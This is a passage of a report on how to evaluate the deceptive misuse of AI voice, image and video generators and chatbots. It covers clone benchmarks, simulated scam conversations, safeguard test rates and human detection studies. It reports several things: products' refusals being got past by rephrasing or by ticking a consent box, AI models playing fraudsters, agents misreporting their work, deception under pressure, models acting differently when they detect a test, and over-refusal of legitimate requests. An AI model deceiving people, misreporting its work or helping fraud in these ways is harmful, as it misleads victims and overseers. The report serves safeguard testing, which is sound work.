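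The best detector had an equal error rate of 0.57% against MelGAN, an older vocoder. Against the three voice cloners, the best rates were 5.46% (YourTTS), 24.94% (MaskGCT) and 30.86% (FireRedTTS-1S). Some detectors had rates above 60% against the last two, which is worse than guessing. Pooling the results would have hidden much of this variation. For example, the XLSR-SLS detector had a rate of 2.58% against one text-to-speech system and 48.36% against another.

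All eight detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of fakes, so these numbers partly reflect the age of the training data. The numbers are better evidence about the generators than about how well detection could work in use. Jin and colleagues found a similar spread with nine detectors, with median equal error rates ranging from 0.67% for OZSpeech to 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS. They caution that the detectors may have responded to differences in recording conditions or scripts as well as to traces of synthesis.

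The two benchmarks also show that a similarity score means little by itself. MaskGCT scored 0.96 in Mao and colleagues' tests and 0.57 on clean English recordings in Jin and colleagues' tests, which used a different embedding network. In Mao and colleagues' tests, even FastSpeech2 scored 0.67, although it used a generic voice and did not clone anyone. Yang and colleagues give a case in which the score rose from 0.754 to 0.905 when the compared audio included the real sample that the model had received. Evaluators should therefore publish any similarity score alongside the scores for unrelated speakers and for two genuine recordings of the same person.

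Composite scores can also mislead. Mao and colleagues rate YourTTS above MaskGCT overall (0.829 against 0.734), although MaskGCT's clones were closer to the target voice and harder to detect. Their formula also rewards speed and small size, which matter to app developers, so it ranks the two models in the wrong order for an assessment of misuse.

Yang and colleagues argue that standard evaluations of synthetic speech cover naturalness, intelligibility, similarity and efficiency but mostly leave out fraud, disinformation and attacks on voice authentication. A voice is biometric data, and open models and cheap services have made it easy to imitate. They want developers to disclose where their training voices came from and whether the speakers consented, to break results down by speech community, and to test whether others can trace synthetic speech after its release. They consider the objection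 that more criteria would complicate evaluation and make results harder to compare, and reply that practices in a young field usually diversify before they converge.

Their diagnosis holds for most speech benchmarks, though *RVCBench* is a partial exception because it includes scam scripts and detectors. Their proposed remedy, testing whether clips can be traced, is less complete. Tracing a clip helps investigators after a fraud, but a traceability test would not show whether a novice could have made the clip or whether the grandfather would have paid.

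### Faces and moving images

Evaluators measure likeness in images in much the same way, with face embeddings and cosine similarity. The score depends on the reference photo, since a face looks different with changes in light, angle and expression. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), which is about protecting people from image generators that copy their likeness, compares each generated image with four photos of the person and averages the scores.

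A generator can also get a high score by pasting in the face from the photo it received, with the same expression and angle. *AnyPhoto* (2026) uses a benchmark that guards against this. Each test case has a real picture of one to four people, a written description of it and separate reference photos of the same people. The generator receives only the description and the reference photos, and the main score measures how similar the generated faces are to those in the real picture. If the generated faces are closer to the reference photos than to the real picture, the generator has been copying. This matters for deception because somebody who fabricates evidence usually needs to show the person in a new situation.

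*AnyPhoto* separately reports control, measured by how well the image matches its description, and an automatic score for beauty. Beauty is a poor measure of realism, because a badly lit phone snapshot may be more convincing as evidence than a handsome portrait.

The target's fame is another source of error, because a model's training data may include thousands of pictures of a celebrity but none of a private person. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) tests the transfer of one person's face onto another person's performance, using 240 target faces in four groups according to how much the two people differ. As a check, it recalculates the scores after removing targets who closely resemble somebody in the evaluators' own training data, which leaves 170 pairs, or 165 under a stricter rule. Face-Adapter, one of the methods tested, scored 0.501 on the full set and 0.505 on both reduced sets, so the remaining faces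 were apparently about as hard as the full set.

Evaluators often measure realism with preference ratings, in which people see two outputs and choose one. Some leaderboards convert these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected win in 64% of comparisons. The preferred image may still be an obvious fake, since both images can be unconvincing and people may choose the prettier one. A better test of deception would mix in real photographs and ask people which picture is real.

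Video must also be consistent over time. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists requirements that include stable facial geometry, lighting, lip and eye movement, and background from one frame to the next. A fake can look plausible in every frame and still fail these requirements. Averaging scores across frames can hide the failure. For example, using invented numbers, a face whose similarity to the target alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 has the same mean as one that stays at 0.6. Evaluators should therefore also report how much scores vary between frames.

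### Conversations with a simulated victim

Language models can now easily write a single convincing message. Keeping up a deception while the other person asks questions is harder, so tests that run over many turns are more informative. In a typical test, one language model plays the deceiver and another plays the target, and a fixed rule or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) records the outcome.

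*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) reports on 18,648 simulated dialogues of this kind, divided almost equally among ten types of fraud, including romance scams and the impersonation of police officers or acquaintances. The evaluators tested models as attackers and defenders in Chinese and English, counting how often the attacker succeeded and how often the defender detected the scam. The attackers' behaviour differed measurably between the two languages, so results in one may not carry over to the other. Because all the people in the scenarios are fictional, even the acquaintance dialogues do not test whether a model can write like a particular real person.

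*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) covers one scam in more depth, an advance-fee fraud in which a buyer on an online marketplace pays for something that will never arrive. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations. Grok refused every time. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 73% of the 1,004 in which the model complied.

A model's success rate depends heavily on which conversations the evaluator counts. In 120 attempts, a model called Muse played the seller 65 times and gave a warning instead the other 55 times. It obtained payment in 58 conversations, which is 89% of those in which it played the seller, the second-highest rate of any model, but only 48% of all its attempts. The 89% is closer to a measure of ability, and the 48% to a measure of what a fraudster would get. The 89% is still uncertain, because the conversations Muse agreed to may have been easier.

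Anthropic's Opus obtained payment in 22% of its conversations. It had recognised the scam in all 25 of those, so the low rate may be due to reluctance or to a lack of skill. Grok's zero is not evidence of its ability either way.

These tests differ from similarly named tests of whether a model deceives on its own account. *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, puts AI agents under pressure during office-style tasks and checks whether they misreport what they did. Misuse starts with a person who wants the deception, so a model's tendency to lie about its work is weak evidence of how well it would serve a fraudster. The method is still useful, though, because *AgentDecept* judges each claim when the agent makes it, and a later correction can hide an earlier lie from anyone who reads only the final answer. This timing also matters in a scam test, where the victim may have paid before the correction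 came.

### Weak prompting and easy victims

Under-elicitation happens when evaluators use poor prompts, poor inputs or too few attempts, and so get less out of a model than a determined user would. The model then looks less capable than it is.

In voice cloning, results depend on the length of the reference recording. Jin and colleagues found that similarity rose steeply as the recording grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, and that some of the stronger models kept improving with longer recordings. A test with three-second clips would therefore understate what a fraudster could do with the granddaughter's videos. The team also mostly ran each model with its recommended settings, which is fair for comparing models but doesn't establish the best that each can do.

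Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting a usable clip. Suppose that only 30% of a model's clips are good enough (an invented figure). If the attempts are independent, a fraudster who makes ten and keeps the best has at least one good clip with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An average over all clips suits a live call, where the fraudster can't try again. For a voicemail, the evaluator should score the best of several clips, since the fraudster can choose which one to send.

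Short tests probably understate how often models deceive in text. *LH-Deception* (2025) reports that GPT-4o deceived in 63.7% of its long, pressured interactions. The same model's rate was 29.3% on DeceptionBench, a benchmark that Huang, Sun and colleagues published in 2025. Both tests concern the model's own deception, but they differ in their tasks as well as their length, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. It still makes a low deception rate on a short test less reassuring.

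The effort that goes into prompts and retries should still match the deceiver's skill and time in the scenario.

Simulated victims can distort the result in either direction. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) describes a training tool whose simulated target is instructed to be kind and understanding so that it falls for scams more easily. This instruction is sensible in a tool for teaching people to step in, but in a benchmark it would raise every model's success rate. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, half of the paid conversations ended by the third turn, which also suggests a rather trusting buyer.

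Two studies have compared simulated users with real ones, though in customer service rather than fraud. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and lacked realistic frustration, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

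It is hard to know how far this carries over to scams. A customer wants the agent to succeed, but the target of a scam has good reason not to cooperate. A language model playing the target might also be more suspicious than a 78-year-old man who is frightened for his granddaughter, because it was trained on many warnings about fraud. Simulated success rates are probably good enough for a rough comparison of models that face the same simulated victim, but not for estimating how many people would pay.

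*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends validating a simulated user before relying on its conversations. The evaluator could check whether the simulated grandfather stalls, asks personal questions and hangs up about as often as people do in recorded scam calls.

### From a high score to a working phone call

A model that leads a benchmark may still be too slow for a live scam. In the call to the grandfather, the clone has to generate speech at least as fast as a person talks. Jin and colleagues report the computing time for each second of speech, all on the same type of graphics processor. On the clean English recordings, Qwen3-TTS, which scored well on likeness, needed 2.02 seconds. F5-TTS needed 0.61, and the verifier accepted 94% of its clips. F5-TTS is therefore the greater concern for the live call, at least on that hardware.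 The evaluator should also measure the delay before the first word.

High scores do not mean uplift either, since anyone can already download the models in that benchmark. A new product that produces likenesses only as good as theirs could still help a novice who cannot install an open model, but similarity scores do not measure ease of use.

The verifier also differs from the grandfather in that it compares only sound. Yang and colleagues note that beyond a certain score, further gains make little difference to how similar two voices seem to people. The grandfather may notice that his granddaughter never calls him "Grandpa", or he may be too alarmed to notice anything. Telephone lines also remove some detail from real voices.

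## Testing whether safeguards stop deceptive requests

A model's ability to clone voices matters less if the product built around it refuses to clone a stranger's voice. To test the safeguards, the evaluator turns them back on and sends the product requests it should refuse. The share it carries out is the fulfilment rate. The evaluator also sends legitimate requests that look similar, and the share the product refuses is the wrongful refusal rate. A product that refuses every request has a fulfilment rate of zero but is useless, so either rate means little without the other.

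### From a policy to two lists of requests

The evaluator first needs a policy clear enough for two people to apply it separately and mostly agree, and "No harmful impersonation" is too vague for that. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a five-step process. The first step turns each line of a developer's usage policy into a requirement that specifies what the safeguards must prevent and what kind of deceiver they must stop. For example, "Users may not impersonate others" could become "the product must prevent a novice with a $20 subscription from cloning a private person's voice without her permission". The developer then lists its planned safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The document recommends that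 third parties gather the evidence or at least assess it.

The list of safeguards affects how testers should set up their accounts. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, act on people already using the system, while others, such as identity checks, keep deceivers from getting access. If the developer gives testers accounts that staff have already approved, the test does not evaluate the identity checks.

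Each prohibited request then needs a legitimate partner that resembles it. These pairs are invented.

| Prohibited request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|
| Clone a stranger's voice and have it beg her grandfather for money | Clone an actor's own voice to read the same lines in a radio play |
| Show a politician confessing to fraud in a realistic news report | Show the same politician singing about the budget in a labelled satire |
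| Make a company director appear to order a payment in Spanish | Dub the director's real speech into Spanish, with permission |
| Clone a woman's voice from home videos without her knowledge | Restore a patient's voice from home videos, at her request |

The words in the radio play are identical to the fraudster's, so a filter that reads only the text cannot separate the two requests. They differ in whose voice is used and whether that person agreed. If the product cannot get this information, any setting that stops the fraudster also stops the actor. For each pair, the evaluator should therefore note what information the product has that could distinguish the two requests.

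The testers run both lists through ordinary customer accounts, recording the date, the product version and the settings. They also need a scoring rule, fixed in advance, that distinguishes refusals, harmless substitutes, partial results, garbled clips and usable clips. A garbled clip would not help a fraudster, but it needs its own category because the safeguards did not stop it and the next version of the model may produce clearer speech.

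### What 12 failures in 300 mean

Suppose the product carries out 12 of 300 prohibited requests (all the figures in this part are invented). Its fulfilment rate p is 4%. One way to calculate the 95% confidence interval, which works well for low rates, is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%.

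A fraudster can try more than once. If each try independently has a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. A refusal rate of 96% therefore offers little protection against someone who keeps trying, unless the product suspends accounts after a few attempts.

In practice, attempts to get past a safeguard are rarely independent. At one extreme, 4% of requests might work every time and the other 96% never. A fraudster who sent one randomly chosen request 25 times would have only a 4% chance of success, while one who sent 25 different requests would have about a 64% chance that at least one worked. An evaluator can test how close a system is to this extreme by repeating some requests and rewording others.

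A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A product that fulfils 1% of such requests would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zero failures in 300 are thus compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, at which at least one of 25 independent tries would succeed 22% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

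Now suppose the developer makes the filter stricter and repeats the test, with 300 legitimate requests alongside.

| Filter setting | Prohibited requests fulfilled | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 300 (4%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Strict | 3 of 300 (1%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

Whether the strict setting is better depends on how much the extra 75 refusals matter and whom they affect. If 60 of the 90 refusals came from 75 requests to restore a patient's voice, the product would refuse 80% of those requests, which the 30% average would not show.

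### Voice-cloning products and the ticked box

In March 2025, the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

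NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required a live recording, but that the testers easily got past this check. Only Descript's safeguard, which made the user record a specific consent statement, was somewhat effective, though still not secure. Accounts of the test therefore differ on whether four or five products were weak. Four of the six charged nothing for a custom clone, while Resemble AI charged $1 and ElevenLabs $5.

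One employee's voice is far too small a sample to estimate a fulfilment rate. But a larger sample would hardly matter for the four products that use a declaration, because anyone willing to lie can tick the box.

Senator Margaret Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, has since questioned voice-cloning companies in letters published by the committee (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at non-consensual cloning it had detected, how many of those it caught only after the clone existed, and what percentage of attempts to clone prohibited public figures it stops in real time. ElevenLabs told Axios that it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human reviews (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Lovo, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond.

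A company cannot calculate that last percentage from its logs alone, because the logs do not identify the attempts it failed to notice. Testers can supply the missing total by sending a known number of prohibited requests.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July, describes the clearest retest, which was of Speechify. Testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice. They then had the product speak scripts from known scams, including a frightened grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail. Speechify still relied on users to declare that they had consent. It also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but this check failed. The complaint comes from an advocacy group that wants regulators to act, so the testers had little reason to look for requests that Speechify would refuse. However, its account of the missing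 consent check matches what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

Speechify may be changing this. Its *Voice cloning consent* describes a stricter process for the company's API, the interface through which other software uses the service. The speaker reads out a phrase that Speechify issues, and the company compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice to be cloned. Speechify plans to switch off an older process that accepts a name and an email address, but has not yet announced a date. The federation tested Speechify's consumer products, so its results do not show how well the new API check works.

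The change is harder to see at ElevenLabs. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) lists a block on the voices of public figures and a "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user. Both were already on the company's list of safeguards in March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me*. ElevenLabs' developer page *Get Pvc Voice Captcha* covers the check for professional clones, for which the company recommends at least 30 minutes of audio. For instant clones, which need a minute or two of audio, *Instant Voice Cloning* still tells users to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice. The block on public figures would not cover the granddaughter, so her protection may depend mainly on that confirmation and the company's moderation.

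Live consent checks can block legitimate users, a problem that only legitimate test requests would reveal. A patient who has already lost her voice cannot read a phrase aloud, and Speechify states that it does not accept permission passed on by someone else. The check that stops a fraudster would also refuse her, unless the company offers another way to give consent.

### False news footage and borrowed faces

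In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They used the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, after leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's policy was to refuse those. They entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, rephrased it up to twice. Sora produced videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and five more after rephrasing, for a total of 16 (80%). Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. Sora produced videos for all five of the claims that had originated in Russian influence operations.

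With 20 claims, the 95% interval around that 80% runs from about 58% to 92%. If each attempt had independently had a 55% chance of producing a video, three attempts would have produced videos for about 91% of the claims, leaving about two refused. Sora refused four, including two false health claims, so some subjects probably set off the filter more reliably than others. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why Sora made some videos and not others. They sent no legitimate requests, so the test cannot show whether OpenAI could have blocked more of the false claims without blocking satirists and film-makers.

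Sora's protection of real people worked better, though not perfectly. On 10 October 2025 the testers obtained videos resembling the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On 15 and 16 October the same request failed on several user accounts, as did similar requests for Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have fixed the gap by then, or the first result may have been luck. Either way, testing on a single day would have given a misleading result.

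OpenAI had named "nonconsensual use of likeness" as a risk in a document released at launch. It told NewsGuard that it applies extra safeguards to videos in which users insert their own uploaded likeness. Outsiders can learn from such statements which risks a developer considered, but to judge the protection they would also need to know how many prohibited likeness requests the developer tested, how many succeeded, and whether the people depicted were famous.

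Other reports on Sora are less systematic. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) relays a Guardian story in which misinformation researchers generated videos of mass shootings and bomb scares despite Sora's ban on content that promotes violence. This shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often. Jiang and colleagues measured such rates for video generators, but not for impersonation.

Avatar platforms, which produce a realistic speaking person from a script, have had even less public testing. In October 2024, researchers tested Synthesia's avatar generator and other AI systems in a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's ARIA pilot, and the company Humane Intelligence helped run it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under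 wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards of the systems they tested.

The number has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Forty experts with two more days would presumably have found more failures. The institute never published the report, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and none of the failures The Decoder describes involves avatars. Outsiders therefore know that an avatar product was tested, but not how it performed. Two smaller findings are still useful for designing such tests. Some of the safeguards on Meta's language model Llama failed in languages other than English, and some categories in the institute's framework were reportedly too vague to use.

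### Models that refuse to help but agree to persuade

Language models usually refuse an open request for help with a serious crime, but the research organisation FAR.AI found in August 2025 that many would try to persuade someone else to commit one. In its test, evaluators instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement and give it a first message in which the user states an opinion. They then count how often the model tries. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment, and on the unambiguously harmful ones even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of cases.

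In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models. On the clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion close to 0% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Gemini result depended heavily on the test conditions. Two sentences in the instructions told Gemini 3 Pro that it was taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without them, its fulfilment rate fell to 75%. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering had a larger effect, with a rate of about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. Rates also rose and fell across the previous year's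 Gemini Pro releases, with no clear trend. A fulfilment rate therefore applies only to one version at one setting, and an evaluator should test the setting a deceiver would get by default as well as the other available settings.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. Kowal and colleagues count this as progress, but a teacher preparing a class on conspiracy theories might think the model was wrong to refuse. Deciding whether such a refusal is correct requires a written policy.

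The test measures only willingness, because it would be unethical to check whether arguments about terrorism persuade real people. It also does not involve impersonation. Its main lesson for deceptive misuse is that a model can refuse a request for help but still carry out much the same task when the wording assigns it a different role.

### Requests that look innocent one at a time

A romance fraudster might ask a chatbot for a dating profile, then for a warm reply to a lonely widow, then for a story about a delayed flight. An honest person could make any of these requests. An evaluator who scores them one by one would find nothing wrong with the system's responses, even though together they make up most of a scam.

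Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, built a test for this problem at the AI Security Institute. It covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, each with three kinds of criminal, from a lone novice to an organised group. Every conversation had 12 prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. One version made the criminal purpose explicit, and the other gave an innocent reason for requesting the same information. The team ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 language models.

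A language model graded each response from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use it, and 88.5% scored 1 or 2. A 2 means that the model answered with generic information, so this figure is not a refusal rate. By subtraction, about 6% scored 3, for a tailored draft that still needed work, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, for material ready to use. The innocent-looking versions got more help than either the openly criminal ones or standard attempts to override the models' safety instructions, though the amount of usable help stayed low.

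The 5.6% is the share of individual responses that were usable, but a fraudster cares about the whole conversation. If every response had the same independent chance of being usable, about half of the 12-prompt conversations would contain at least one usable response. The true share is probably much lower because, according to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the usable responses came almost entirely from models with weakened or removed safeguards.

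Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models add little risk of fraud. That seems fair for their set-up, but they fixed the prompts in advance to compare the two versions cleanly, whereas a real fraudster would read each answer and adjust the next question. The institute also notes that the study did not cover generated images, audio or video, so it did not test the risk from a caller who has a cloned voice as well as a script.

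Refusing every innocent-looking step would be a poor remedy, because a bank employee who trains colleagues to spot fraud would ask many of the same questions as a fraudster. A safeguard that checks an account's whole history has more information to use. To test it, the evaluator needs complete sequences from both kinds of user, such as 12 requests each from a fraudster and a trainer.

### Errors in the scoring

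Evaluators use LLM judges because people cannot read 20,000 responses. Mai and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against expert scores, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with the experts on how usable a response was came to 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts. The judge did about as well as a human on how much information a response gave (0.79 against 0.76).

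Agreement figures like these do not show whether the judge tends to miss fulfilled requests or wrongly flag refusals, and that matters when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the product fulfilled 12 of 300 invented requests. If the judge misses 10% of fulfilled requests and wrongly flags 2% of refusals, it will on average flag 10.8 of the 12 fulfilled requests and 5.8 of the 288 refusals, for a measured rate of 5.5% instead of 4%. If the product had refused every request, the measured rate would still average 2%.

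An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-flag rate, then dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that gives (0.055 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 4%. Having people check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest is safer still. For voice clones, they have to listen to the clip, not read a transcript.

Another error arises when the model detects that it is being tested. Requests with made-up names, round sums and a tidy statement of criminal intent do not resemble what a fraudster would type. A model that detects the test might refuse more often than in ordinary use, or less often if it treats the request as having no real consequences. The drop in Gemini 3 Pro's rate could be an example of the second effect, but Kowal and colleagues removed both the mention of a research study and the plea to persuade at all costs,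 so either sentence could be responsible.

Evaluators can make test results more representative of real use by writing requests in the style of real customers and keeping some unpublished, so that developers cannot train on them. A developer can also have reviewers label a sample of real traffic. If the product refuses 96% of prohibited requests in the test but only 80% of those that reviewers find in the sample, the test requests were too easy to recognise or refuse.

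### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The results of Mai and colleagues support testing retrained copies of open-weight models as well as the official versions. Some of the models they tested were "uncensored" ones, which lack safeguards and are widely available online. 22.5% of these models' responses were ready to use or better, about four times the share for all the models together. The evaluator should report the rate for such a version next to the rate for the official one. The rest of the uncensored models' responses still fell short of ready to use, so part of the remaining protection came from the models' limited ability, and newer models may be more capable.

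For a hosted product, the effort needed to get past the safeguards may be a more informative measure than the share of requests refused. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* outlines how a developer could have red teamers attack each safeguard separately, estimate the effort involved, and combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow a deceiver down. Two products with the same 4% fulfilment rate could require very different amounts of effort if one suspends an account after three prohibited requests and the other allows thousands.

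Any such estimate goes out of date as people find and share new ways past the safeguards. The institute suggests continued testing after release, or a standing reward for anyone who reports a new way past them, so that the developer can respond when the risk rises. A developer can fix a hosted product within days but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

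## Measuring whether people can tell synthetic media from real

The success of a fraud that uses a synthetic clip depends partly on whether the listener notices anything wrong. Researchers study this with perception experiments, in which participants look at or listen to real and synthetic items and answer a question about each. These experiments belong to the human interaction level, although participants don't have to act on their answers.

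### Setting up the experiment

The real and synthetic items should differ only in their origin. If the fakes have sharper pictures or different subjects, participants can learn to spot them without noticing anything synthetic. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) gave Google's Veo 3.1 the first frame and a written description of each real video, so that every scene had a real and a generated version. The study cropped out visible watermarks and showed no participant both versions of a scene.

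The level of chance, the score a participant could get without perceiving any difference between real and fake items, depends on the mix of the two. With equal numbers of each, it is 50%. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, showed each participant ten fake images and five real ones, so anyone who called everything fake would have scored 67%. They avoided this problem by reporting accuracy on real and fake images separately.

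Another solution is to show a real and a synthetic item side by side and ask which is synthetic. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used this design in one of the experiments in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. A participant who tends to call everything fake gains no advantage from that tendency, because exactly one of the two faces is fake. The design is less realistic, though, because the grandfather has no genuine call to compare with the suspicious one.

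### Is it AI, or is it the same person?

Experimenters can ask listeners whether a voice is AI-generated or whether two recordings come from the same person. An impersonator only needs to fool listeners on the second question. A grandfather who believes his granddaughter is calling may blame any oddness in the voice on crying or a bad connection.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both questions. They cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service and recruited 604 listeners. In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When the pair involved two different people, software had picked the second speaker because the two sounded similar.

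The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs with two real clips of one speaker, 83% of pairs with a real clip and a clone, and 11% of pairs with two different speakers. The last figure shows that listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked the same question about 100 American public figures, using clones from another commercial generator, Cartesia Sonic 3. Their 1,290 listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of separate real recordings of one speaker, 59% of pairs with a clone and 26% of pairs with two different real speakers.

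Listeners accepted the Cartesia clones less often than the ElevenLabs clones (59% against 83%), but listeners in the Cartesia study also accepted far fewer of the genuine pairs (69% against 100%), probably because those recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. A fairer measure is how far the acceptance rate for the clones rises from the rate for a stranger towards the rate for the real person. This is (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or 77%, for the Cartesia clones and (83 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 81%, for the ElevenLabs clones. The comparison is rough because one study reports averages and the other medians, but it suggests that the two sets of clones were about equally convincing.

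For 26% of Tang and Groh's 400 pairs with a clone of the same speaker, most listeners thought the voices belonged to two different people. A fraudster might avoid some of these failures by listening to the clone before making the call. Voice-likeness scores from software are not a perfect substitute for human listeners, who accepted clones less often than the scores would predict based on how they judged real recordings.

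Few of these results come from listeners who knew the speaker well. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not pick the speaker's name from a short list. Studies they review suggest that people who know a voice are better at recognising it across different recordings. This could help the grandfather notice a poor clone, or lead him to accept an unusual recording as a variation of a voice he knows.

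There is little evidence on how well people detect clones of familiar voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised whose voice had been cloned, but the clone did not give them the same impression as the person they remembered. A fraudster imitating a relative could still succeed if the victim recognised the voice and attributed the difference to distress.

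### Separating discrimination from suspicion

In Barrington and colleagues' second experiment, the other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Both figures are needed because a listener can catch more clones simply by labeling more clips as AI-generated, including real ones.

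Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell fakes from real items from the tendency to call things fake. If the fakes are the signal, a hit is a fake that the participant calls fake, and a false alarm is a real item that the participant calls fake. The measure of discrimination is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the participant labels real and fake items "fake" at the same rate, and a higher d' means the participant distinguishes them better.

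These two listeners are invented. The last column assumes that half of the clips are fake.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Listener B | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | 57.5% |

Listener B catches more fakes but is slightly worse overall at telling real from fake. B would mistake a relative's real emergency call for a fake about two times in three.

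A separate measure, the criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], describes the tendency to call things fake. Listener A's criterion is 0, which indicates no bias either way. Listener B's is about −0.61, and a negative value indicates a bias towards calling things fake.

The average rates in Barrington and colleagues' second experiment give a d' of about 0.7, which means listeners did only modestly better than chance. The same rates give a criterion of about 0.1, which means they leaned slightly towards accepting voices as real.

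### Results for older and newer generators

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 56 papers. Its preprint was titled *As good as chance*. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the generators in the studies below.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, though results varied widely between studies. An evaluator needs to know how people respond to the output of one system, so an average over many generators is of little use.

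*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults on video in November 2025. Each watched 18 clips of everyday scenes, nine real and nine generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared ways of making a video. Its 87 viewers watched 18 ordinary real clips, six clips that Veo 3 made from text, six that LTX Video made by animating a still image, and six real videos that Wan VACE extended beyond the edges of the frame.

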